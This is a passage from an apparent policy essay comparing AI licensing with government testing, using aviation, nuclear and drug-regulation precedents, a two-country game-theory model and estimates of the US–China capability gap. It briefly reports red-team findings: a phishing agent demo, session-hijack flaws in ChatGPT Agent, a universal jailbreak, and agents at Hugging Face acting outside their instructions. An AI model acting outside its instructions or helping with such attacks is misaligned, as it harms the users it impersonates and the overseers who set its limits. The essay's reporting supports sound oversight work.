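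Amodei writes that a fixed list of requirements is very likely to direct 95% of the compliance work to things that matter little, while leaving out some of the biggest risks. Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. A company can rewrite its own policy quickly, but US agencies make rules slowly, which Mark and Scher consider one of the largest obstacles to licensing AI.

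Licensing could also delay updates. If every change to a model needed approval, a developer that discovered a weakness in a safeguard might have to wait before fixing it. The FDA has explored letting the first approval of a medical device that uses AI also cover a defined set of later changes. An AI authority could approve security repairs in advance in the same way, and require a new application only when a change might add dangerous abilities.

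Supporters of licensing answer the wider objection with staged release, in which a small group uses the model first. The waiting period was useful to the organisations that got early access to Mythos, because they could look for flaws in important software before attackers had the same tool.

Staged release works best for dangers that a limited number of defenders can deal with in a few weeks. It is less useful in biology, where giving vaccine researchers a model for a month wouldn't produce a vaccine. People with ordinary uses for the model also have to wait. Even in cyber defence, a small hospital outside the first group depends on someone else to find the flaws in its software, and then has to install the fixes before the model is released to the public.

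Staged release also requires someone to choose who gets a model first. Large companies are obvious candidates because they run important systems and already know the officials involved, so staged release can strengthen incumbents. Officials could also abuse it by granting early access as a valuable favour, as in the scenario where one political party gets a model before the other. A law could reduce both problems by setting public criteria for early access and a date on which it ends.

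A blocking power causes less delay than a licence because it holds up only the models that officials act against. The difference in delay would be smaller if developers sought informal approval before release to avoid being blocked, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.6.

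## The argument for testing without licensing

Supporters of public testing have to show that it is worth the money, as well as that licensing has faults. They argue that governments have to understand frontier models before they can write sensible rules for them, and that developers tell more to people who can't punish them. They also argue that researchers who don't approve models can report bad news freely because they have no past approvals to defend, and that a testing body can start at once and change its methods without new legislation.

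### Knowledge before rules

A week before Britain's institute opened, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak asked in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He said the government would build its own expertise before legislating, because he didn't want to leave the testing to companies "marking their own homework". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made the same argument that November and expected the institute's findings to inform later regulation.

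American officials have made a different case for testing without licensing. When Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, he promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk reported. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its heading. Lutnick treated testing as an alternative to regulation, so his reason for holding back on regulation, unlike Sunak's, still applies once the government knows enough.

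Early tests show why a government might want to learn about AI models before it writes licensing rules. For the 2023 AI Safety Summit, METR demonstrated an AI agent that researchers had told to steal a student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted an email, but couldn't finish setting up an account to send it from. The AI Safety Institute wrote in February 2024 that such agents regularly got stuck. A licensing law based on that evidence would probably have focused on people misusing chatbots. It might have done little about agents acting outside their instructions, as they did at Hugging Face in 2026.

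Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied to Sunak the same day in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023). He called the idea that people don't understand AI "overly bleak" and pointed to research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. Models also change faster than anyone can study them, so a government that waits for full understanding may wait forever. It could avoid this by announcing in advance which findings would lead it to legislate, such as a test in which a model gave beginners substantial help with a biological weapon.

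Some politicians already want more than voluntary testing. Early in 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell co-sponsored a bill under which CAISI would develop voluntary testing standards. By October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), she wanted NIST to set standards for frontier models, with "continuous" testing by government and outside groups and independent audits of compliance. Her staff hadn't decided how to enforce the standards but mentioned civil and criminal penalties.

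### What developers tell a body that can't punish them

Sunak said AI companies had already trusted Britain with privileged access to their models. The department hoped to build on that trust by having the institute pass information between companies, since competition law and worries about trade secrets limit what they can tell each other directly. For example, if one developer found a new way around its safeguards, the institute could warn the others.

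A developer might tell a tester about a problem that it would hide from a licensing authority. In a hypothetical case, a company finds a weakness in its model a week before launch, and outside help with fixing it would be worth $20 million. Telling a testing body costs the company nothing, but telling a licensing authority brings a 30% chance of a delay costing $200 million, which is an expected loss of $60 million. Even counting the value of the help, the company would be $40 million better off keeping quiet. A $500 million fine for concealment would change that only if the authority had more than an 8% chance of finding out. A licensing authority can therefore get honest answers too, but it needs inspectors or whistleblowers.

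Aviation offers evidence that people are more open with a body that can't punish them. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA has since received well over a million reports. But those pilots still need licences, so the scheme shows the value of a confidential channel, which a country could have with or without licensing.

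The main objection is that a developer can withdraw voluntary access. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK's AI Safety Institute their latest models before release. When the AI Safety Institute did get access, it could usually only send the model prompts and could not examine the training data.

Access has improved since then, but in September 2026 the British institute did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, for a reason outside its control. Anthropic released the model only to American organisations, and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra that week. Later in the month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan,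 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them. One official said this was "because they're American companies".

The administration reversed its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph story carried by The Straits Times. The episode shows that voluntary access is fragile, since a friendly government's request was apparently enough to interrupt it, even without legal force. A British release licence wouldn't have helped much, because Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested a stronger measure, which was to make access for testers a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. A company that withheld one model would then risk its other British sales.

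### Researchers with nothing to defend

A licensing authority that finds a danger in a model it has approved also has to admit a mistake. David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, described this problem to a Senate committee in 2004, after Vioxx's manufacturer withdrew the painkiller because it raised the risk of heart attacks. He said the office that had approved the drug was also in charge of responding to later evidence against it, and that it had resisted his warnings. UK AISI has no such conflict. It had no approval of its own to revisit when it reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often in simulations than earlier models had.

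But a tester without licensing power can still come under political pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that members of Congress began asking in August why its reports had stopped appearing. Critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Testers who depend on invitations also have a reason to be tactful, as METR acknowledged after investigating OpenAI.

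A director with a fixed term and a legal duty to publish would better protect researchers. Congress could provide both protections at either a testing body or a licensing authority, so freedom to report bad news is only partly an argument against licensing.

### Starting without a new law

Speed is a clearer advantage of testing without licensing. In a May 2024 progress report from what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote, "First, we built state capacity". He had joined the government less than a year earlier, and the institute already had a technical team. The European Commission, by contrast, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

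A testing body can also abandon a bad test as soon as its staff discover the problem. An American agency can't change binding rules that quickly, but as Khan notes, the slower process lets the public object and helps companies plan. It also makes the agency's work harder for a minister to undo. Lutnick remade the American institute by announcement, but nobody could have abolished a statutory licence that way.

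### Whether findings change what developers do

Developers have fixed some problems that government testers found. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes.

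Anthropic gave a similar account that month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and the company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of patching that one flaw. The companies chose which cases to publicise, but their accounts are specific and show that a tester doesn't always need legal power to make a model safer.

It is much harder to find a developer that delayed a release because of a government test. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. That isn't an example, because no published finding came first. Anthropic's new filter for Fable isn't one either, because it followed a legal order and the researchers who found the weakness worked for Amazon.

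The public evidence therefore covers only inexpensive fixes. A fix that takes a day costs a company little and protects its reputation. No known case shows how a company would respond if testers found a danger that would take six months to remove. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing means little unless the law also lets a regulator keep a product off the market until the regulator approves it. The fixes to ChatGPT Agent suggest that this claim is too broad, but it may well be right about dangers that are expensive to remove.

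Test findings can also influence companies through their customers. ABC News compares AI testing with the US government's car crash tests, in which researchers crash vehicles into walls and share the data with the public. Buyers can compare the results, so a manufacturer can lose sales to a safer car without having broken any rule. To have the same effect, AI testers would need to publish results for competing models in the same format, but the American centre has stopped publishing.

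### When people mistake a test for approval

Suppose a hospital is choosing an AI model, and the supplier's brochure says accurately that a government institute tested it before release. The institute may have spent two weeks testing the model on cyberattacks and never asked it about drug doses, in which case the hospital has learned nothing about the risks to its patients. If the hospital skips its own checks because of the government test, its patients will be less safe than if the test had never happened.

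Few customers are likely to read the AI Safety Institute's disclaimers, and even people close to the process can blur the distinction between testing and approval, as the dispute over OpenAI's "green light" for GPT-5.6 showed.

Khan sees a related danger in OpenAI's plan for CAISI to develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. If those companies shaped the standards, an authoritative public institute would lend the government's credibility to the industry's preferences, which Khan considers worse than having a more modest institute. Courts could also be misled if a company that harmed someone cited the government's test as proof that it had been careful.

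Testers could reduce this risk by publishing, with every result, a short statement of which version they tested, how long they spent and which dangers they didn't examine. A legislature could also forbid companies from advertising a test as an endorsement. People would rely even more heavily on a licence, but they would at least be relying on a decision the authority had actually made.

### The nuclear precedent

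A country that wants both testing and licensing has to decide whether one organisation should do both. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and the details of that case favour a different division from one between testing and licensing, although people who want to separate those two roles can cite it.

A 1954 law required the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to license reactors and protect the public from them. In 1972 and 1973 the commission held hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. Experts from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety criteria. The officials who controlled much of the money for safety research were also responsible for developing new reactors, so researchers who raised doubts risked offending their funders.

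The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the development of nuclear technology to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. But Congress kept safety research and licensing together by giving the NRC its own research office, so that it wouldn't have to depend on the industry or the promoters of nuclear power for evidence.

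On this precedent, the American testing centre already combines jobs that should be separate. NIST calls it the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and asks it to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards, while its staff also look for dangers in the industry's products. Giving the centre licensing power without removing its promotional work would recreate much of the conflict that Congress ended in 1974.

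Separation didn't solve everything. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. More recently, critics have made the opposite complaint, that a regulator responsible only for safety has little reason to approve anything. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

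### Aviation's separate investigators

Aviation offers a better argument for separating some researchers from the regulator. When the US National Transportation Safety Board began work in 1967, it belonged to the same department as the FAA. In June 1972, the rear cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew open over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew managed to land. The board recommended that the FAA require a safer door lock and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor.

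The FAA relied on an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead of making the changes compulsory. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10, near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The investigators had identified the danger almost two years earlier but had no power to make anyone act on their warning.

Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent in 1975, reasoning that investigators may have to criticise the regulator and can't do so properly from inside the same department. The board still can't ground an aircraft, but it has legal powers that UK AISI lacks. It can demand documents and testimony, and the transportation secretary has to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days. Manufacturers contribute their expertise to investigations, and courts can't admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits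 for damages. By the board's own count, recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations.

An AI testing body could have similar powers without being able to block a release. The right to demand a model would solve the problem of withdrawn access, and a duty to reply in public would make findings harder to ignore. The board's record is weaker evidence that testing is enough by itself, because the FAA can make the board's recommendations binding. The board also investigates mainly after accidents, which would be too late for the worst harms from AI.

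### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the certification on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it paid the salaries of the roughly 1,500 people who had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them.

The MAX had new software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that the software could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights the company raised this to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA specialists didn't learn of the change. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. Another 157 died on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March.

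Congressional investigators later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees with certification duties who responded, 39% reported potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could do certification work and prohibited companies from interfering with it.

The Boeing case is a warning about the American AI bills that would have developers hire private verifiers. A verifier that depends on a developer's fees could face the same pressure as Boeing's employees, even as a separate company. It is therefore more urgent to keep testers independent of the developer than of the licensing authority.

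The FAA's conduct also supports the argument about past approvals. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Its reluctance to overturn its own certification may not have been the reason, but a tester with no certificate to defend would have found it easier to publish that estimate.

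### Too few experts for two organisations

The shortage of experts that led the FAA to rely on Boeing is worse in AI. Khan writes that the expertise for frontier evaluations barely exists outside the leading companies, so a government has to hire from them and then guard against conflicts of interest when staff move back. A licensing authority that only read other people's test reports would still need specialists who could spot a bad test. If a government could recruit only six biologists with the right clearances, splitting them between a testing body and a licensing authority might leave neither with a working team.

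Khan also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for one government team to assess directly. Direct assessment would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own assessors, and the team could work close to the classified information it needed.

ControlAI's plan to make UK AISI a licensing regulator goes further. The group notes that the British government has already promised to make the institute a statutory body, but Parliament could do that without creating a licensing system. It could give the institute a secure budget and a legal right to examine models, but no power to refuse a release.

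In the American version of its proposal, ControlAI wants the institute to leave the Commerce Department. Commissioners with staggered terms, roughly balanced between the two parties, would run it, and fees from the companies it regulated could fund it. These arrangements address weaknesses of the present centre, which a commerce secretary can reorganise at will and which operates on $10 million a year. But a regulator that depends on fees from the industry may hesitate to shrink it.

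Converting the existing institutes into a licensing authority would give it experienced staff from its first day. But developers made their agreements with bodies that promised not to decide on releases, and would probably be more guarded with a licensing authority. The institutes would also have to learn to license while their testing methods were still immature. Khan warns that new agencies often underdeliver when they have to build several unfamiliar capabilities at once.

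If shortages force a country to use one organisation for both roles, the country can still separate some of the work inside it. Testers could publish their findings before a different group of officials decides on the licence, so that everyone could see when the officials had overruled them. An outside body should investigate serious failures, and it could be small because such failures are rarer than releases. In UK AISI's 2026 cyber evaluation, for example, agents attacked real organisations. If the institute had also been the licensing authority, it would have had to judge a model's safety and its own mistakes in the same investigation.

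## Why one country's licence may not be enough

A licensing authority's refusals have force only where its country's law applies. Suppose Canada had the strictest licensing law in the world. A criminal abroad could still download a model that a Chinese company had published, run it on rented chips in a third country and use it to shut down a hospital in Toronto. The Canadian authority would have had no say in the model's training, release or use.

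People who think licensing needs international coordination point to cases like this one, where the harm crosses a border. Developers can build and host models in countries that don't require a licence, and Canada can't keep open weights out because anyone with an internet connection can copy them. All of this makes a national licence less useful. A country that delays its own developers could also lose ground to one that doesn't. Bhutia wrote in *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* that most leading AI countries had kept their rules light because they hoped for an edge over the others. Each country might therefore decline to require licences even if all of them would be better off requiring them together.

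### A two-country example

In a hypothetical case, two similar countries, A and B, decide separately whether to license. Licensing costs a country 3 units in staff, paperwork and delayed products. It also makes dangerous releases rarer, which lowers the expected loss by 2 units in each country.

| | B licenses | B doesn't license |
|---|---|---|
| **A licenses** | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 1, B gains 2 |
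| **A doesn't license** | A gains 2, B loses 1 | Neither gains anything |

If A licenses alone, it gives up 3 and gets back 2, while B gets 2 and gives up nothing. If both license, each gets 2 from its own licence and 2 from the other's, for a net gain of 1. Both would prefer that to having no licences at all. But if B licenses, A gains 2 by not licensing and only 1 by licensing. If B doesn't license, A loses 1 by licensing. A does better without a licence either way, and so does B, so neither licenses. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

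Suppose most of the harm stays in the country that releases the model. Licensing still costs 3, but it lowers the loss at home by 4 and the loss abroad by 1. A gains 1 by licensing alone, and 2 if B licenses too, so A should license whatever B does.

More generally, let h be the reduction in loss at home, f the reduction abroad and c the cost. Licensing alone pays if h > c, and licensing together pays if h + f > c. The two countries need an agreement only if the cost lies between those values:

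h < c < h + f

If the cost is higher than h + f, they shouldn't license even with an agreement.

The need for coordination therefore depends on how much of the risk crosses borders, but the total size of the risk matters too. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If an American licence prevented an expected loss of 100 units from a pandemic that hit every country equally hard, the American share would be 4 units. That is more than the cost of 3 units, so the United States should act alone, even though other countries would get 96% of the benefit.

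Competition can recreate the dilemma. Suppose, as before, that licensing saves 4 at home and 1 abroad, but that a country licensing alone also loses 2 units of business to the other country's developers. If A licenses alone, it now loses 1 and B gains 3. If both license, customers have no reason to switch and each country gains 2, but either would gain 3 if only the other licensed. The countries may then need an agreement because customers can switch to foreign developers, even if most of the harm stays at home.

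### Why testing is different

Suppose that testing a model costs 1 unit and the findings are worth 2 to each of two countries, A and B. If A does all the testing, it gains 1 and B gains 2. This is unfair to A, but A still gains by testing, so the test happens. If they share the work equally, each gains 1.5. If governments test models without the power to block them, they also don't delay releases, so developers have no reason to fear losing customers to a foreign rival.

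Open weights make it easier to test foreign models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testers downloaded the Chinese model from Hugging Face and ran it on their own servers, so they didn't need an agreement with its developer. Britain and the United States also shared the testing of Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described the model while Moonshot was still preparing to publish its weights.

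The benefit of 2 units depends on somebody using the findings, for example to repair vulnerable software before criminals get the model. Sharing also depends on politics. In September, the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the British testers. A government can still test models for itself if it stops sharing, but it may end up worse off if it requires licences when other countries don't.

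### How far behind other countries are

How long a national licence can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation depends on how soon developers elsewhere can match it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index of AI capabilities. On that index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

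Estimates for 2026 disagree, partly because testers choose different benchmarks. In April CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including hacking, science and mathematics. The model was about two months behind the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's. On a public test of fixing software, V4 scored 74%, close to the 79% scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On an unpublished test, in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the unpublished one is probably the better guide.

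The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautioned that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and noted that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI found a widening one. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which limited its ability to favour American models.

In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some commentators concluded that China had caught up. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, building the part of a website that users see. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 was about six weeks behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding tasks. It was more than four months behind on Epoch AI's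 index, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty.

Percentages can also mislead, because they don't show how long a competitor would need to catch up. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap between the United States and China "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. A competitor might take a week or half a year to make up that lead.

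A licence is meant to control dangerous abilities, so a Chinese model that builds better websites does little to undermine it. The British and American testers found K3 well behind the newest American models at hacking. However, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the Chinese model K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a demanding hacking test on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so people could download it five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

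| Chinese model | What the testers measured | Who measured it | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Ability in five fields | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall ability | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | CAISI | About 4 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | scaling01 | About 1.5 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
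| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | AISI | About 4 |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer gap for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. Most of the estimates for hacking therefore fall between four and seven months, as UK AISI's did in July.

Anthropic limits who can use Mythos 5 and watches for dangerous requests, but Moonshot can't do either for people who run K3.1 Pro on their own computers. AISI didn't need to get round any safeguards, because K3.1 Pro refused none of its hacking tasks. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. The simulated networks had stronger defences than those in AISI's earlier tests, though neither model completed the hardest of them.

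In the two-country example, suppose a licence that kept an ability out of circulation for a year would save 4 units at home. If an equivalent foreign model arrives after five months, the licence saves only about 1.7, which is less than its cost of 3. This calculation understates the saving if people use the five months to repair software, because the repairs still protect them after the foreign model arrives. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this kind of gap "preparation time" for defenders.

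The same estimates suggest that a quick review wouldn't erase the United States' lead. The delays that Washington imposed or requested in June kept Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 from the public for less than three weeks, and the lowest estimate of the lead in the table is about six weeks. A review that took as long as a typical drug approval could erase it.

### Chips and distillation

The United States already slows Chinese developers without the Chinese government's agreement, which is evidence that one country can affect what happens in another. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so they didn't have to import them. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences in order to restrict that access.

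The rule could considerably slow the release of new Chinese models. Moonshot expects to release major models at least 12 months apart, instead of six, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The newspaper's unnamed sources also said that Z.ai had missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation of their models. The chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 further, into 2027.

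Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases would less than double its average lag behind the frontier. Suppose each new model starts four months behind and falls another month behind every month until Moonshot replaces it. The company would be seven months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and ten months behind if it released one every 12 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible Chinese lag slightly lower, at up to nine months.

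Other Chinese companies may fill the longer intervals. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Z.ai itself released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November while its flagship was late. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models about three times its size. Chip controls also give Chinese companies a reason to design models that need fewer chips, and to buy Chinese chips.

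The effect of an American licence depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which is training on the outputs of other models. If they rely heavily on American models, a licence that delays an American release also delays the Chinese models that learn from it. We can't tell from Mythos 5 how heavily they rely on them. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, but for most of the five months the public could use Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards. scaling01 thinks distillation explains some of China's recent progress but that outsiders don't know how much. Another explanation is that catching up is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown which directions work.

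### Have developers moved or withheld products?

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice in 2025. In 2024 it warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested. California passed a lighter law, SB 53, the following year, and no leading developer appears to have left because of it.

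At least one smaller AI company has moved abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Observers mostly linked the move to American limits on investment and chips, so it is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to a licensing law. Manus also built its product on other companies' models and could leave without moving a data centre. A frontier developer needs enormous computing facilities, which take years to build. It can rent them abroad, as Chinese companies have done, but a developer that left the United States to avoid a licence would probably still need American chips, and Washington could deny it access to them.

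Withholding a product from one market is much easier than moving, and companies have already withheld AI products from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't offer its next multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The terms for its Llama 4 models in April 2025 again excluded people and companies based there. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules, but released them on European iPhones the next spring.

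Neither company was avoiding a licence for frontier models. Meta's dispute was largely about privacy law and the use of Europeans' posts as training data. But these cases show that companies will withhold a product from a rich market for months or longer, especially if they can't tell what the rules require. Companies might do this less under a licensing law with clear criteria than under a vague law that required no licence.

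The United States has also caused its own companies to withhold models from other countries. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 everywhere because of an order about foreign nationals. In the two-country example, A's licence could only help B, by making dangerous releases rarer. But in June, people outside the United States lost a product because of a decision their own governments had no part in.

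scaling01 suspected in July that legal uncertainty was leading OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their most capable models everywhere. That would make China look closer than it is. For example, suppose an American company finishes a model in January but releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equally good one in July. The public record shows a gap of three months, though the true gap is six. scaling01 presents this as an opinion, and there are other possible reasons for holding a model back. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April because it was worried about misuse, before the government had restricted any of its models.

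### The case for acting alone

Some people argue that one country can usefully license by itself because so few countries develop leading models. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index counted 50 models from the United States and 30 from China. Judging by Epoch AI's evidence, an American licence would have covered every model that set a new record from 2023 to 2025, while each was new and defenders knew least about what it could do. Britain is in a weaker position because most of the models its people use come from abroad.

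A country without a leading developer can still set conditions for selling models there. Suppose meeting those conditions would cost a developer $300 million. If the developer expects to make $2 billion from that market, it will comply. If it expects $100 million, it will stay away, and the country will have neither the model nor any influence over it. A developer is much more likely to comply for the EU, with about 450 million people, than for a country like New Zealand.

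Italy tried something similar with privacy. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. About four weeks later the company restored the service with an age check and clearer information about privacy. Italy has fewer than 60 million people, and OpenAI may have made the changes partly because it worried that other European regulators would follow.

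Conditions of sale can also help people in other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies apply European rules worldwide because a separate version for Europe would cost more. With AI, this would probably happen for only some requirements. If the EU required a developer to test a model for help with biological weapons before selling it there, the developer would have the results wherever else it sold the model. But if the EU required a filter, the developer could switch it on only for European users.

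Market access gives a country little influence over open-weight models. In January 2025 the Italian authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek, whose app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the company's models and run them privately. A ban can stop law-abiding organisations such as banks and hospitals from using such a model, but criminals will ignore it. Conditions of sale also don't apply to a model that a foreign developer uses only internally.

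Even without a leading developer of its own, a country with large data centres could also license them, as ControlAI proposes, and deny computing power to a foreign company training a dangerous model. The company could look for another data centre, but if it were Chinese, the American chip rule would limit its choices.

China's rules weaken the claim that American restraint would leave frontier AI to unregulated competitors. Chinese developers already wait for official approval before they launch public services at home. But the approval tests mainly check for forbidden content, and a company that only publishes weights for foreigners may not need to pass them. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that the approval process does little about severe risks. The model never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often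 than other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones.

Chinese officials could add tests for hacking and biology to an existing system. They have domestic reasons to do so, since a criminal in China can use GLM-5.2 against a Chinese hospital as easily as against one in Toronto. If they think the harm at home outweighs the burden of testing, they may act without any agreement. If they think the harm would fall mostly on other countries, they will probably want something in return, such as similar limits on American models or better access to chips.

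## Ways for countries to coordinate licensing

Countries can start coordinating without a treaty by having their testers agree on how to run an evaluation, which doesn't commit any country to licensing. At the other extreme, governments could create an agency whose inspectors visit data centres. The table shows four forms of coordination, starting with the least binding.

| Form | What countries share | Who decides on a release | How cheating would come to light |
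|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Methods, software and some results | The developer or national authority, as before | Another institute repeats the test |
| Mutual recognition | Test results or whole licences | For tests, each country; for licences, one country on behalf of several | Countries review each other's testers and authorities |
| Certification of countries | Minimum rules for national regulators | National regulators | An international body audits the regulators |
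| Agency or treaty with inspection | Binding limits, and information about data centres | National regulators within the treaty's limits, or the agency itself | Inspections, chip records and whistleblowers |

### The network of testing institutes

Because a model's score depends on how testers run the test, governments that want to compare results need to agree on the details first.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched for this purpose in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In its mission statement (2024), the network described its members as technical organisations.

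The network changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations* linked the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from theirs. The new aim of better measurement is narrower, but an American administration that dislikes AI regulation may find it easier to support.

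The network's joint exercises have mostly produced lessons about testing. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. The second tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the work of automated graders.

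The third exercise covered AI agents, specifically leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The testers concentrated on methodological problems because agent testing was so new. Like UK AISI in its cyber tests, they found that a final score can hide what an agent did during the task. The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises don't include the United States, whose companies make most of the leading models.

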